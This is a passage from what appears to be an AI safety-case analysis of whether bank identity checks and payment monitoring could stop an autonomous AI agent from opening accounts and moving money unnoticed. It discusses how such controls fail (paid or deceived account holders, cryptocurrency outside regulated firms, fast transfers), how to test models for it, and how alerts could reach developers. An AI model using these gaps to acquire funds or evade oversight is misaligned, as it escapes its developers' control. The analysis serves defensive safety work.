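As far as public evidence shows, the claim that an AI needs a human's participation is mostly right for bank accounts. Meow's agents need a human owner to pass the identity check, and nobody has confirmed that Manfred managed without one. But the institute's published failures came from models available by April 2025, so they may not apply to newer models. The human also doesn't have to understand or approve of what the agent is doing. A careless owner, a deceived jobseeker or someone paid $150 can supply a name. A developer may therefore claim that an agent needs a person's name, but should not count that person as a supervisor.

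The claim that an AI could not move large sums for long without being noticed is most defensible for stolen money, if the developer specifies how much and how long. It is weak for wages or an owner's own funds. Even when a bank notices a problem, it may not stop the transfers. More than $5 billion moved through TD Bank accounts after the bank had decided to close them.

A safety case could defend wording like this, with figures in place of the brackets:

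> Identity checks and payment monitoring at regulated firms would slow any attempt by the system to obtain and move [sum] within [period], make it more expensive, and create chances to detect it. These controls would not make the attempt impossible, and they do not cover cryptocurrency that the system controls directly.

### What a developer would have to show

To support even the modest wording, the developer should first measure how often a capable model gets past the controls. The test should use the current model with good image tools and with its tendency to refuse removed, so that a failure reflects inability. The developer should also test whether the model can recruit account holders. Fake adverts like those in the Dutch study may be a safe way to do this, because everyone who responded to them reached an awareness page and nobody lent an account.

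The test should cover the number of attempts an agent could realistically make. A 1% success rate per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 independent attempts. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate per attempt must be below about 0.05%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take almost 6,000 attempts without a success. A simulated check could run that many tests, but it would have to resemble the checks at the weakest real firms, since an agent can choose where to apply. Each new model would need its own test.

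The second requirement is independence from other safeguards. Suppose the developer's own monitoring fails 10% of the time and the banks' controls also fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. But if in 5% of cases the model is capable enough to beat both, and the remaining failures are independent, both fail about 5.3% of the time. Banks' controls have the advantage that they keep working if someone steals the model's weights, which would remove the developer's monitoring. A developer must still avoid counting them twice. If a safety case says that the model can't rent computers or hire people because it can't pay, one working account defeats both claims.

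Finally, a bank's alert has to reach someone who can stop the agent. A bank's suspicious activity report names the account holder, and the bank may not know that software controlled the account. The developer, who could shut the model down, would normally hear nothing. To count detection in its safety argument, a developer would need an agreed way for banks or the authorities to report suspected AI cases, staff who can identify and suspend the model, and exercises that time the process from start to finish. More than half of the money that left known mule accounts at Lloyds went within an hour, so a process that takes a week might prevent further payments but would rarely recover money already sent.
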